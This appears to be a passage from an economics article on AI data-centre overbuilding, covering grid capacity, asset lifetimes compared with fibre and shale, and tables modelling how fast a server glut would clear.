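A data centre's power connection may be its most valuable part to someone outside the industry. In parts of West London, where data centres had taken up much of the local grid's capacity, some housing developers heard in 2022 that they might have to wait until 2037 for electricity, according to Marciniak. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of the country's electricity in 2024. If some of these data centres closed, homes and factories could use their grid capacity.

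That only works where other people want the power, as they would near a city. A substation built for a single rural campus may have no other users. Marciniak warns that utilities and local communities could have to pay for infrastructure after the data centre it was built for has left. Power lines last for decades, so households could still be paying for them long after the data centre's chips are gone.

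### How quickly would a glut clear?

| | Fibre | Shale wells | AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Useful life | 20–30 years | Most of the oil comes out in the first two years | Five to six years in the accounts; seven to nine in some clouds |
| Resale value in a bust | Less than 7 cents on the dollar for Tyco's undersea network; about 13 cents on average for the overseas networks that American companies sold | Depends on the oil price and how much oil is left | Probably low, because the likely buyers would be selling too |
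| Other uses | Any kind of data, but only along the same route | None, though anyone can buy the oil | Almost any AI work, in any data centre with enough power and cooling |

Because the equipment has a short life, a bust would leave less behind, but unwanted capacity would also disappear sooner. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, sees this as protection for the company. On Microsoft's July 2026 earnings call, an analyst asked what it would do if the industry had overbuilt. She answered that chips and servers are the largest part of the spending and have fairly short lead times, so if demand changes, "you just slow down".

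A company that slows its spending stops adding to a glut, but it still has the servers it already bought. In a fast-growing boom, most of those servers are new. The table shows how much of a fleet, measured by purchase cost, would still be in service if a company stopped buying servers and retired each one after six years.

| Years after purchases stop | If spending had been flat | If spending had grown 70% a year |
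| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 83% | 97% |
| 2 | 67% | 92% |
| 3 | 50% | 83% |
| 4 | 33% | 68% |
| 5 | 17% | 43% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |

After three years without buying any servers, the fast-growing company would still have five-sixths of them. Retirements would therefore clear little of a glut in that time, and growing demand would have to clear most of it. If half the servers were idle when purchases stopped and the need for servers then grew by 40% a year, customers would fill them in just under two years. It would take longer if better software kept letting each server do more. The telecoms carriers were using only 5% of their capacity, so they needed demand to grow 20-fold, which takes more than four years even if demand doubles every year.

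Start-ups, universities and other customers would be able to rent computing cheaply for a few years. Rents could fall close to running costs, which might be only 40% of what owners would need to charge to break even. Once the glut cleared, someone would have to buy new chips at full price, whereas people who bought dark fibre in 2003 could keep using it for another 20 years.
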